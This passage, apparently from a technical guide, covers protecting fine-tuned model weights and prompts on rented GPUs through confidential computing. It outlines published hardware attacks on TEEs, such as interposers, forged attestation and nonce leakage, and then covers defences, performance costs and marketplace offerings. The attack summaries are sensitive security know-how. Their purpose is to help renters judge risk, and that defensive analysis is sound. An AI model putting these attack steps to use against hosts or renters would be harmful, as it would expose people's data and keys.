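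When several GPUs answer prompts together, each normally receives its share of the weights over the encrypted PCIe link, and only intermediate results cross the unencrypted NVLink. Those results might reveal something about the prompts. Training is riskier because some common methods also send the weights over NVLink. Tapping such a fast connection inside a running server is far harder than copying a file, but the host has the access to attempt it because he owns the server. The 8-billion-parameter model needs only one GPU, so it avoids this problem.

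Blackwell's data-center cards have circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, according to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 still limited the B200 to one GPU per confidential VM, but a user in the thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked together over encrypted NVLink under driver 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) lists support for up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the B300.

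Someone renting a single GPU in a larger server should check how the host divides the server. For its confidential containers, NVIDIA requires the host to put every GPU in the machine into confidential computing mode and assign them all to one VM. But the 2025 release notes allowed several confidential VMs on one Hopper server, with one GPU each.

#### Does the B200 encrypt its memory?

The H100's memory holds the weights unencrypted behind the firewall, so some sellers are wrong to describe GPU memory as encrypted on all H100-class cards. Spheron, a GPU marketplace, makes this error in its guide to confidential computing for the H100 and later models.

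A renter should assume that the B200 doesn't encrypt its memory, because none of NVIDIA's documents on the B200's confidential computing mode claims that it does. The best evidence is in the release notes, which describe the single-GPU modes for Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 in almost the same words. Only the RTX PRO 6000 entry adds that the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, and NVIDIA would have had good reason to say the same of the B200 if it were true.

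The cheaper RTX PRO 6000 has stronger memory protection than the H100 and B200, but it probably also needs that protection more. Its memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, and someone could try to attach probes to the connections between them and the GPU. The H100 and B200 have their memory in the same package as the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker would have to open this package to probe it, with a high chance of destroying the chip.

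NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of hardware, as one protected system of 72 GPUs, 36 NVIDIA Vera processors and the connections between them. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus and the whole NVLink network. NVIDIA says the design protects GPU memory, but this could mean a firewall, as on the H100, rather than encryption.

### What stays exposed when everything works

The host can switch the machine off, cut its network connection or refuse to start the VM, so NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves the operator responsible for availability. An interruption may cost the renter money, but it doesn't reveal the weights, because the temporary keys disappear with the VM. The same document excludes physical attacks and side channels, which matter much more when the adversary owns the hardware.

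Flaws in the renter's own software are a more ordinary danger. The model server works with unencrypted weights and prompts inside the VM, so anyone who takes control of the server can read them. The host controls the network, so he can attempt this by sending whatever he likes to any open port. Attestation doesn't prevent this. If the renter built the VM with a server version that has a known security hole, the measurement will still match and the key server will release K.

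The key server also needs protection, because an attacker who takes over its administrator's account could change the list of approved measurements and have K sent to his own VM. A renter who uses software from a marketplace or another company also has to trust whoever built it, since a measurement can confirm which program is running but not that the program is free of malicious code.

Confidential computing also can't protect data that the workload sends out unencrypted. If a model server logs every prompt to an outside monitoring service, that service can read the prompts. Text printed to the VM's console may go straight to the host, because the hypervisor usually provides the console. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* says that any component with access to unencrypted weights, prompts or answers must be inside the attested part of the system.

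That rule also applies to web traffic. Many services decrypt HTTPS on a separate gateway before passing requests to the model server. If the host or the marketplace runs that gateway outside the confidential VM, it can read every prompt and answer, even though the weights remain safe. The renter needs the HTTPS connection to end inside the VM or another attested one. During training, he also has to encrypt each saved version of the model before the VM writes it to the host's disk.

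## What can the machine's owner still do against confidential computing?

The protection that Intel and AMD promise for their confidential VMs excludes attacks that need physical access to the machine. That exclusion is fairly easy to accept in a large data center, where an attacker has to get past guards, cameras and locked cages before touching a server. But a host who keeps an H100 server in his own building can open it whenever he likes.

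NVIDIA's promise is harder to interpret. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, by which they mean that interposers on the PCIe and memory connections cannot leak data or code. But they also exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and don't explain how the two differ. Two months later, researchers announced that they had stolen keys from Intel and AMD servers with an interposer that cost less than $1,000.

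### The TEE.fail attack

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the traffic between the processor and its DDR5 memory on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they bought theirs second-hand and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same. Their device could record traffic from only part of the memory, so they altered the operating system to place the data they wanted there. A marketplace host already has the administrator rights needed to do this.

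On the Intel machine, which had Intel's top trust status, "UpToDate", they extracted a key that Intel certifies for the processor. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, so anyone who has it can produce a valid report with any contents. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed to extract the key at about 15 minutes. It also notes that one forged report passed with UpToDate status even though its measurements were nonsense.

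On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, did not prevent this. It stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory, but the interposer captures the same encrypted data on its way to the memory modules.

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as platforms the attack extends to. These include both Intel processor families that NVIDIA has validated for its confidential containers. Intel repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and for the same reason AMD has no plans for a mitigation, according to The Hacker News. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so these servers will probably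 remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged report passes the renter's check.

### How encrypted memory gives away a key

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS. The encrypted value C depends only on the VM's memory key M, the address a and the data P:

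C = E_M(a, P).

The encrypted link to the GPU uses a number that changes with every message. This memory encryption has no such number, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the memory module receives the same encrypted value twice.

Suppose a program stores the current patient's blood group at one address, and the host records these encrypted values, shortened here to two characters: 9C, 41, 9C, E7, 9C. He can tell that the first, third and fifth patients have the same blood group. If he was the first patient and has group A, he knows that the other two do as well. With a few more known cases, he could match every encrypted value to its blood group without learning M.

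The host can't read model weights this way. AES-XTS encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight of the 2-byte weights in the running example. A block can have 2¹²⁸ different values, far too many for a dictionary.

Signing software is more vulnerable because it handles a secret in small pieces. To sign a message with hash h, a common method called ECDSA picks a one-time secret number t, calculates a public number r from it, and then computes

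s = t⁻¹(h + rd) mod n,

where d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns t can rearrange this to get

d = r⁻¹(st − h) mod n.

One signature is therefore enough to reveal the private key. The program works through t a few bits at a time. If each piece is 4 bits, the program looks up one of 16 prepared values for it. An observer who recorded the encrypted form of all 16 values as the program prepared them can tell which one it looks up. A 256-bit t has 64 such pieces, and matching all of them gives the observer t.

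Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to get Intel's key from a single signing operation. They also extracted a private key directly from a program belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, and used it to obtain the network's master key. So better protection for Intel's key would not be enough. In the running example, the host might be able to extract the VM's temporary private key in the same way and use it to decrypt K, the key to the weights.

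### A genuine report from another GPU

Chuang and colleagues also found they could present an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own. The report proves only that a genuine GPU is in confidential computing mode somewhere, not that the renter's VM is using it. They tested this on dstack, software from the company Phala for running containers in TDX. A notebook server and a chatbot interface both passed NVIDIA's check while running without TEE protection.

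A host with a stolen Intel key could use the same method to get the fine-tuned weights:

1. The renter's key server sends a nonce and asks for reports from the processor and the GPU.
2. The host forwards the nonce to a genuine H100 elsewhere, perhaps one that he rents by the hour, and gets a genuine report.
3. He forges the processor's report. It contains the measurement that the renter expects, but also a hash of the host's own public key.
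4. The key server finds nothing wrong, encrypts K with the host's public key and sends it to him. He decrypts the 16 GB file on his disk.

The nonce doesn't help, because it only proves that the GPU's report is recent. The host may not have to attack a processor himself. He could buy a stolen Intel key from someone more skilled, because the key can sign reports on any computer. Reports signed with the same stolen key should carry the same processor's identity, so a key server that kept records might notice if one processor seemed to be in several places.

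NVIDIA doesn't appear to have tied its GPU reports to particular VMs since then, but others have combined GPU and VM reports themselves. Patidar and colleagues put the GPU's report inside the signed TDX report, and a draft submitted to the IETF, the main internet standards body, defines a combined attestation result for TDX VMs and their GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This should stop a host from pairing a genuine VM with a report from an unrelated GPU. However, a host with a stolen Intel key can still forge a TDX report and put the unrelated GPU's report inside it.

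The GPU can't make up for a processor whose security is broken. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential containers on clusters of servers, describes the processor as the trust anchor for attestation. Even if NVIDIA tied each GPU attestation report to one VM, a host with a stolen Intel key might connect his own H100 to an unprotected VM and forge the processor's half of the attestation.

### Interposers before and after TEE.fail

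Two earlier attacks, both public by the end of September 2025, used interposers on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from the same group as TEE.fail, targeted SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. According to the Ritual essay, it also cost under $1,000 and produced a signing key in less than 45 minutes. The researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report and received its shared secret.

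Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. The interposer manipulates the signals between processor and memory to reach locations that should be off limits. According to KU Leuven, the attack works on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace. It targets DDR4 memory, which is still relevant to people who rent H100s because AMD's Milan processors use it and NVIDIA supports those processors for confidential computing.

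Battering RAM's technique doesn't work on DDR5, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does. It uses an interposer that has $159 worth of parts, runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. The interposer makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the old encrypted data stays in place. The processor then decrypts this data normally, because neither TDX nor SEV-SNP checks whether memory holds the latest value written to it (*freshness*).

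On Intel machines, the researchers used this to tamper with the tables that control which memory each VM can reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears a new table by overwriting it before use. If that write is lost, the table keeps whatever the host put there in advance, and a VM the host controls can access any address in the machine.

The owner's next options depend on how the machine protects memory integrity. In TDX's default mode, he can corrupt the setting that keeps debugging tools away from the renter's VM. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. He can then copy the VM's memory in readable form and restore the original setting. The VM keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.

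That copy would include the weights if they were still in system memory, and probably the keys that the driver shares with the GPU. A host who had recorded the encrypted PCIe traffic while the model loaded could later use those keys to decrypt the weights. So wiping the weights from system memory once they reach the H100 may not be enough to protect them.

TDX has a stricter optional mode that stops the host from changing another VM's data this way. But the host can still start his own VM and overwrite its launch measurement with that of the renter's VM. Intel's firmware then signs a valid report for the host's VM, and the renter's key server sends K to it. DDRop therefore threatens the weights in both modes.

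DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, although the forged attestation is specific to Intel. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and reports that the researchers are publishing the board designs and attack code. The attack requires both control of the server's software and a few minutes with the open machine, which a marketplace host has from the start but which would be hard for an outsider to get.

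### Attacks that need no hardware

The vendors do promise to stop software attacks, and firmware or microcode updates can usually fix the flaws behind them. Researchers still found several such flaws in 2026, some serious enough to expose weights.

*Mior* (2026) attacks the way AMD's processors set up SEV-SNP. A small security processor fills in a table that records which VM owns each page of memory. The host changes the routing inside the chip so that the security processor reads from and writes to a device he controls instead of the real memory. The security processor's checks succeed, but the real table never gets its protections. The hypervisor can then read and change the VM's memory or forge attestation reports, so the attack can expose both the weights and K.

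*SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential VM has left in an AMD processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Only software with the right to read a cache entry is supposed to have access to it. But the processor predicts where an entry is from a short hash of its address, and the host can choose an address with the same hash. The attack yields samples of data rather than an orderly copy of memory, so small secrets such as K are probably at greater risk than 16 GB of weights.

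*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages confidential VMs. A malicious VM could make the processor briefly read beyond a permitted range, then infer the data one bit at a time from the effect on the processor's cache. The data comes from the module's own memory, so the flaw doesn't directly reveal weights. But a host could carry out the attack without another customer's help by starting a malicious VM on his own machine.

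A dishonest host has no reason to install fixes for such flaws, so the renter's key server should reject reports from outdated firmware. AMD derives each chip's report-signing key partly from its firmware versions, which should stop an unpatched machine from passing as a patched one. Checking firmware versions protects the renter only from flaws that the vendor has fixed.

#### Prompts and activity

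Some attacks reveal what a model is doing without exposing its weights. Memory encryption hides data, but a host can still learn which parts of memory a VM uses.

*OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack on Intel TDX that exploits this to recover prompts. A language model first splits each prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table. The host sends a few prompts of his own to find out where the table's entries are in memory. He then tracks which 64-byte blocks the VM accesses and infers the text from them. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals across several families of models, even though all of the VM's memory stayed encrypted. *OTRO* proposes a defence that makes the pattern of lookups independent of the prompt.

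*SparSEEty* (2026) recovers tokens from model servers that save work by using only part of a model at a time. The parts used depend on the text, so the host can infer tokens by watching which memory pages the VM uses, when it requests more memory and which parts of the disk it reads. A server that loads the whole model into VRAM at the start, as in the running example, should reveal much less through these patterns. TDXRay could still expose a hospital's patient details, even if its model stays secret.

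The leaks Gu and colleagues found on the H100 are coarser. Besides the readable command queues and timing differences, they found that the driver signs but doesn't encrypt its commands for erasing freed GPU memory. The host can therefore see when the GPU clears memory, and might be able to tamper with the signal that the clearing is finished. He can also see a counter advance when a GPU program causes a memory fault. Like the others, these signals reveal activity at most, such as when a job ends.

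In eight-GPU Hopper servers, another weak point is the unencrypted traffic between GPUs, which can include weights during training. An answer in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic. The attacker would need an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary NVLink connection and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the renter to notice.

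### Which defences can an anonymous host offer?

Most responses to the physical attacks rely on someone trustworthy knowing where the server is and who has physical access to it. This is a problem for a marketplace with anonymous hosts.

| Defence | What it requires | Can an anonymous host satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center custody | Someone other than the host controls access to the server | Not on his own premises |
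| Proof of location or operator | A known company or witness vouches for the machine | Not while he is unknown to everyone |
| A list of approved processors | Someone has checked where each processor is | Not without such a check |
| Revocation | The vendor or operator learns that a key is no longer safe | Yes, but so can a thief whom nobody has noticed |
| Encryption that varies with each write, with a freshness check | New server processors | Yes, once he can buy them |

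#### Custody

A guarded data center is a reasonable defense against TEE.fail if the renter trusts its operator. The Ritual essay points out that installing an interposer at a large cloud company would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. A host who works alone can install one without anyone else knowing.

A marketplace's vetted data centers fall somewhere in between, because the host can normally enter his own server cage. Keeping the server in a data center protects the renter's weights only if a separate company runs the building and stops the host from opening the server, or at least supervises him when he does.

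Using more hosts makes secrecy worse. If each host independently has a probability q of stealing the weights, and a renter gives a full copy to n of them, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With an invented q of 2%, one host means a 2% risk, but 20 hosts mean a risk of about 33%.

#### Proof of location or operator

Trusted physical custody of a server helps a remote renter only if he can check it, but a TDX report looks the same whether the server is at a hosting company or in somebody's garage.

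The connection between the renter and the TEE can have a similar problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for web traffic. An attacker could let a renter check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

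Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose checking a second identity. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with its own signing key. Their design ties the VM's report to TPM evidence that a data center can vouch for, so a host can't combine valid reports from different machines. Rezabek (2026) states that this approach relies on the cloud provider to protect the hardware and issue its certificates correctly, though the customer needn't trust the provider with his data. An anonymous host can't take the provider's place, because he would be vouching for himself.

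An alliance also called Proof of Cloud keeps a registry of processors that people have inspected. According to the Ritual essay, only the first level of the scheme is operating, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. Intel has published a different scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a given processor. The tools had not shipped when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent.

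A host could stay anonymous to renters and still use these schemes, as long as the marketplace or a witness knew who he was. But a signature from a host who works at home would prove only that he owns the machine, which the renter already knew. According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to these attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so afterwards.

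Weaker forms of location evidence are easier for anonymous hosts to provide. Patidar and colleagues require a VM to send all later attestation requests from the IP address it started with, which makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk and start it elsewhere. But the host can still attack the machine without moving it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a GPU by small differences in its timing and adds evidence of its place on the network. The method works even on consumer cards and could help a renter notice that a host has swapped machines, but it doesn't hide any data from the host.

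#### Revocation

Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate only after it learns of the theft, and a thief who uses the key sparingly may never be detected.

Under Intel's ownership scheme, an operator can also reset a processor to give it a new identity, which invalidates statements about the old one. This would help an honest data center after a break-in, but it wouldn't protect a renter from a dishonest host, who could extract a key again after the reset.

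#### Better memory encryption

The best defence when hosts are anonymous is a processor that withstands attacks by its owner, because then it doesn't matter who or where the owner is. To stop TEE.fail, the processor would have to mix a number that changes with each write into the encryption, so that writing the same data twice gives different encrypted values. To stop DDRop, it would also need a protected record of which number is current, because otherwise old data stored with its old number would still decrypt correctly.

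Chuang and colleagues note that SGX on older consumer processors used stronger, non-deterministic encryption, but for at most 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up this encryption on servers to support up to 1 TB of memory. Keeping an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up an eighth as much space as the data, or 128 GB for 1 TB, and the processor would also have to protect the counters from rollback. More compact schemes exist, but the researchers consider it an open problem to provide the same guarantees at this scale.

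Until then, software can avoid writing the same secret to the same address in the same form, for example by mixing in fresh random numbers. According to The Hacker News, TEE.fail recommends such countermeasures but says they will probably be expensive. Both Intel's attestation software and the renter's own software would need them, and they wouldn't restore the writes that DDRop drops.

The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware that regenerates its signing key from tiny variations in the silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. An anonymous host could use such a chip without anyone having to vouch for him, but the research program for the signing component alone will take four years.

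## What does confidential computing cost, and can a renter get it on a marketplace?

Despite the physical attacks, confidential computing stops a host who uses only his administrator account. In return, the renter gives up some speed and has far fewer machines to choose from.

### How much slower the model runs

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares two language models with and without confidential computing on a type of Google Cloud machine with one H100. At 10 requests a second, Mistral-7B took about 21% longer to respond with confidential computing on. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 5 requests a second, took 27% to 30% longer, depending on the measure.

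Mistral's total output fell 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and Qwen's fell 17%, from 994 to 820. Wang and colleagues report the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower figure.

The larger model also reached its limit sooner when protected. In a second test, the researchers varied the number of requests in progress at once. The protected Qwen server's throughput stopped rising at 32 requests, with 0.84 completed per second, while the ordinary server's rose until 40 requests, with 1.01 completed per second. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the protected server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. That gap is larger than usual, and it shrank to about 10% once both servers were full. But a renter who planned capacity from measurements taken under light load could run into it. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more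 capacity as a starting point.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found much smaller losses on B200s when they configured the software well. They ran each comparison on the same server, disks and GPUs, and changed only whether the protection was on. They also restarted the server between runs, because leftovers from earlier programs had once made a 2% loss look like 16%. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits from low figures, but they published the bad results too:

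| Workload on B200s | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% less output |
| A 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, patched software | Usually about 1% less, at worst 6.5% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% less |
| The same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% less |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% less |
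| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% more time |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The first row is very close to the running example, since Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and the test used 2 bytes for each. A model server normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential computing mode, the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. At 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. At the same hourly price, each token would cost 64% more.

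NVIDIA's patches move the copying to a separate thread, which removes nearly all of this loss on a single GPU. But in June 2026, the released versions of common model servers didn't include them. It's worth checking for the patches before comparing prices, because having them can matter more than the difference between two hosts' rates.

NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300s with patched software and lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of output. It advertises this as 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings reached that level. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting small losses, although its results agree fairly well with those of Asad and Grunseid. Wang and colleagues found a larger loss on their H100 but didn't investigate the cause, so it is unclear how much comes from the older hardware and how much from unpatched software.

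### Why small pieces of work are expensive

To produce a token, the processor submits a long series of small programs to the GPU, each doing one piece of the calculation. In confidential computing mode, every submission goes through an encrypted command channel. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission with the mode off and 15.7 with it on.

The next test used a simplified decoding step, the work a model does to produce the next token for each of eight users. The step had 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus one multiplication for the output, so the processor made 181 submissions.

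Without the protection, 181 submissions take about 181 × 3.45 = 624 µs. The processor can make most of them while the GPU is still running earlier ones, so they add little to the step's total time, which was 2,644 µs. With the protection, the submissions take at least 181 × 15.7 = 2,842 µs. This is longer than the GPU's calculations take, so the GPU has to wait for commands. The step took 6,358 µs, about 2.4 times as long.

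The measured increase is 3,714 µs, or about 20 µs per submission, so the 12 µs from the simpler test explains only part of it. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 µs as a minimum. They measured about 31 µs per submission when the confidential VM had all eight GPUs.

A CUDA graph avoids most of this delay. The software records the series of submissions once, and the processor can then start the series with a single command. A decoding step recorded as one graph took 2,500 µs without the protection and 2,589 µs with it, about 4% longer. The GPU did the same calculations as before, so the protection adds almost no time to the calculations themselves.

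Real model servers rarely achieve this. vLLM, a widely used one, splits its graph at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) and still made about 185 submissions per step. With eight requests at a time, its output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. The delay per step is roughly fixed, so serving more users at once spreads it over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid expect the delay's share of each step to fall to about 15% on a busy server.

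Graphs don't help with traffic between GPUs. NVLink encryption on the B200 slowed that traffic by 10% to 18%, and training slows most because the GPUs exchange results constantly. When several GPUs serve a model, the delay comes mainly while they read the prompt, and a long answer spreads it over more tokens. Splitting the model across more GPUs than it needs adds traffic for little benefit. In the test with long answers, four B200s delivered 94% of the output of eight, and their percentage loss was half as large.

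Loading the weights is also slower, but it happens only when the model starts. Osuri's *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* puts encrypted transfers to Hopper cards at roughly 4 GB a second, so the 16 GB model would take about four seconds to load. The B200's driver also reserves 700 MB of VRAM, which hardly matters on a card with 183 GB.

### What a host has to provide

A host needs one of the GPUs on NVIDIA's list and a server processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Akash, a marketplace for computing power, accepts AMD server processors from the Milan generation onwards and Intel ones from Sapphire Rapids onwards, according to its hardware list for hosts. However, not every Intel model in those generations has TDX. Akash also accepts some processors that NVIDIA has not validated for its own confidential containers.

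Besides the right chips, a host needs compatible firmware, drivers and system settings. Some early H100 cards came with firmware that doesn't support confidential computing, and their owners need an update from the vendor. Akash requires NVIDIA driver 535.86 or later. For the eight-GPU Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA requires at least driver version 570 and firmware 1.7.0. The host also has to turn on TDX or SEV-SNP in the motherboard's settings and run a recent enough Linux kernel.

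Akash's *Confidential Compute (TEE) Support*, its guide for hosts, lists no paid licence among the requirements, and NVIDIA's attestation tool is free under the Apache 2.0 licence. Setup takes considerable work, since the host installs software for running containers inside VMs, lets NVIDIA's management software switch the GPUs to the right mode, labels each machine and tests the result. The guide also tells hosts not to install NVIDIA's driver on the host system. Ordinary container rentals need that driver, so the same machine can't easily serve both kinds of customer.

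NVIDIA's container design requires every GPU on a machine to be in confidential computing mode and belong to one VM, which is harder on small hosts than on large ones. Suppose a host owns one server with eight H100s and normally rents them to eight customers at $2.50 an hour each. If the renter in the running example needs one protected GPU, the host would have to rent him the whole server, and would need to charge him $20 an hour to earn as much as before. Unlike this host, a company with a hundred servers can set a few aside for customers who want all eight GPUs.

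A machine with a single GPU avoids the problem, but then the rent from one card has to cover the cost of an entire server. A Hopper server can be divided between several VMs outside NVIDIA's container design, but Akash's hosts use the same software versions as that design, so the rule probably applies to them.

Targon sells machines that people can keep at home and rent out on its confidential network, but they are too expensive for most hobbyists. It lists the H100 version at $205,850 and a version with RTX 6000-class cards at $103,500.

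### Who rents out confidential GPUs

Vast.ai doesn't seem to offer confidential GPUs as a regular product. *Absolute Security with NVIDIA Confidential Computing* (Team Vast, 2024) said that some hosts were experimenting with the feature but that complete support was "not yet available". In June 2026, Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* still said that protection from providers varied by host. A renter should assume that an H100 on Vast.ai doesn't come with confidential computing.

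#### Akash

Akash comes closest to what a renter on an anonymous marketplace would want. In summer 2026 it launched a confidential option, which Osuri presents as an answer to the problem of a "completely unknown provider". The renter adds one line to his request, and only hosts that advertise the necessary hardware can bid.

According to Akash's guide for renters, the renter can then send a nonce and get back signed reports from the processor and every GPU, and can have the processor's report tied to his encrypted connection. Akash's command-line tool fetches the reports but doesn't check their signatures or measurements, so the renter needs a separate verifier. Akash's demonstration skips attestation.

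The feature is experimental, and two of its limits affect the running example. Akash can only use images from public registries, so a renter who built unencrypted weights into the image would publish them. He has to deliver them separately, encrypted, and release the key after attestation. The VM also keeps its files in memory instead of on a disk, so it needs enough memory for the image, the 16 GB file, and whatever the model server uses while loading.

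Supply is the bigger obstacle. Osuri warns that a request may receive no bids. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Akash Network* that they couldn't rent an H100 or H200 on Akash for an earlier review, even without asking for confidential computing.

#### Targon

Targon relies on confidential VMs because its hosts are anonymous. According to Targon's *Deploy AI Compute Without Compromise*, the VM's disk stays encrypted until an attestation check succeeds. Manifold Labs repeats the check at regular intervals, for example every 72 minutes.

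Targon also sells ordinary containers and bare-metal servers, so the renter has to choose a confidential product. Targon states that its bare-metal servers "are not confidential". Its guide to virtual machines describes the confidential version as a beta that may be out of stock and may lose data.

The guide doesn't include an attestation step for renters. They pick a ready-made image, wait for the VM to start and log in, so they rely on Manifold Labs to have checked the machine properly. The guide also lists the A100 among GPUs with hardware-backed protection, although NVIDIA's list of supported cards doesn't include it. Renters should choose an H100 or H200 and ask for the GPU's attestation report.

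#### Phala, io.net and Chutes

Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace* rents out H100s, H200s and B300s with Intel TDX. Phala checks the GPU before releasing the workload's keys, and the VM doesn't start if the check fails. Phala explains how customers of its separate inference service can verify the processor's report against Intel's data, either on their own computers or through Phala's website. The website is less useful to customers who don't want to rely on Phala. Phala doesn't name the owners of its GPU machines, so a renter can't tell whether the owners are established data centers or small hosts.

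io.net provides confidential VMs with H200s from its network of suppliers. Its guide *Confidential Compute Attestation* has the renter install NVIDIA's attestation tool inside the VM and run it, which takes about 30 seconds. This is a direct check of the GPU but not of the VM's own software, so the renter needs the processor's report too, and should verify both somewhere the host doesn't control.

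Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* describes the owners of the machines that run its models as "anonymous and permissionless". On 8 November 2026, 10 of the 18 models in its public catalog ran in confidential mode, according to Chutes' *Secure, Private, and Isolated Compute*. Customers of these models send prompts rather than weights. They can fetch fresh attestation evidence for the processor and GPU, and encrypt their prompts so that only a verified TEE can read them. Chutes warns that evidence in the right format hasn't necessarily passed a cryptographic check, and says that some competing services attest only the processor, leaving the GPU exposed to the host.

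| Service | Who owns the machines | Can the customer verify attestation directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | Independent hosts, unknown to the renter | Yes, processor and GPU, with his own verifier |
| Targon | Independent hosts, unknown to the renter | The VM guide gives no way; Manifold Labs checks |
| Phala | Not named | Phala advertises evidence for both; its published steps cover the inference service |
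| io.net | Suppliers in its network | Yes for the GPU, using NVIDIA's tool |
| Chutes | Anonymous hosts | Yes, processor and GPU, for each confidential model |

Confidential GPUs are in short supply even on large clouds, which know who owns their machines. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can get confidential H100s only as spot machines, which Google can take back, or through a queue for spare capacity.

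### What they charge

Only Phala and Targon list hourly prices for confidential GPUs. Targon's figures come from earnings estimates for people who buy its machines, so a renter may pay a different price. Akash's price depends on bids, io.net arranges its confidential VMs on request, and Chutes charges for using a model.

| GPU | Confidential, per hour | Ordinary, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Phala $3.08, Targon $2.00 | $2.00 to $2.70 in March 2026 |
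| H200 | Phala $5.50, Targon $3.00 | $3.99 to $5.22 around May 2026 |
| B300 | Phala $8.50 with a one-month minimum | No comparable price |

The ordinary H100 prices are from SemiAnalysis. The ordinary H200 prices are from Spheron, which charges $5.22 for a dedicated card and lists other specialist clouds at $3.99 to $4.59. Phala's prices are from late November, several months after the others, and GPU prices had changed a lot by then. In May, Phala charged $3.50 for a protected H200, less than any of those ordinary dedicated cards, but its price rose 57% over the next six months or so. Supply and demand for GPUs therefore seem to affect the price more than the protection does, and the table doesn't support a fixed surcharge.

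Lost speed raises the effective price. If confidential computing cuts the H100's output by 15%, as it did with Mistral, Phala's $3.08 an hour is equivalent to $3.08/0.85 = $3.62 an hour at full speed, which is $0.92 to $1.62 more than an ordinary H100 at the March prices. Phala also charges for at least 24 hours, so a renter who only wanted to test the fine-tuned model for an hour would pay $73.92.

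## Can weights be protected without trusting the hardware?

Few hosts have confidential computing hardware, and those who do can attack it with an interposer. Cryptography can in principle hide data from someone who controls the whole machine, and it would work on an RTX 4090 as well as on an H100. But most published methods hide a customer's prompts from a company that already has the model. A renter who runs their own fine-tuned model on a stranger's GPU also wants to hide the weights, which is much harder.

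### Hiding the inputs

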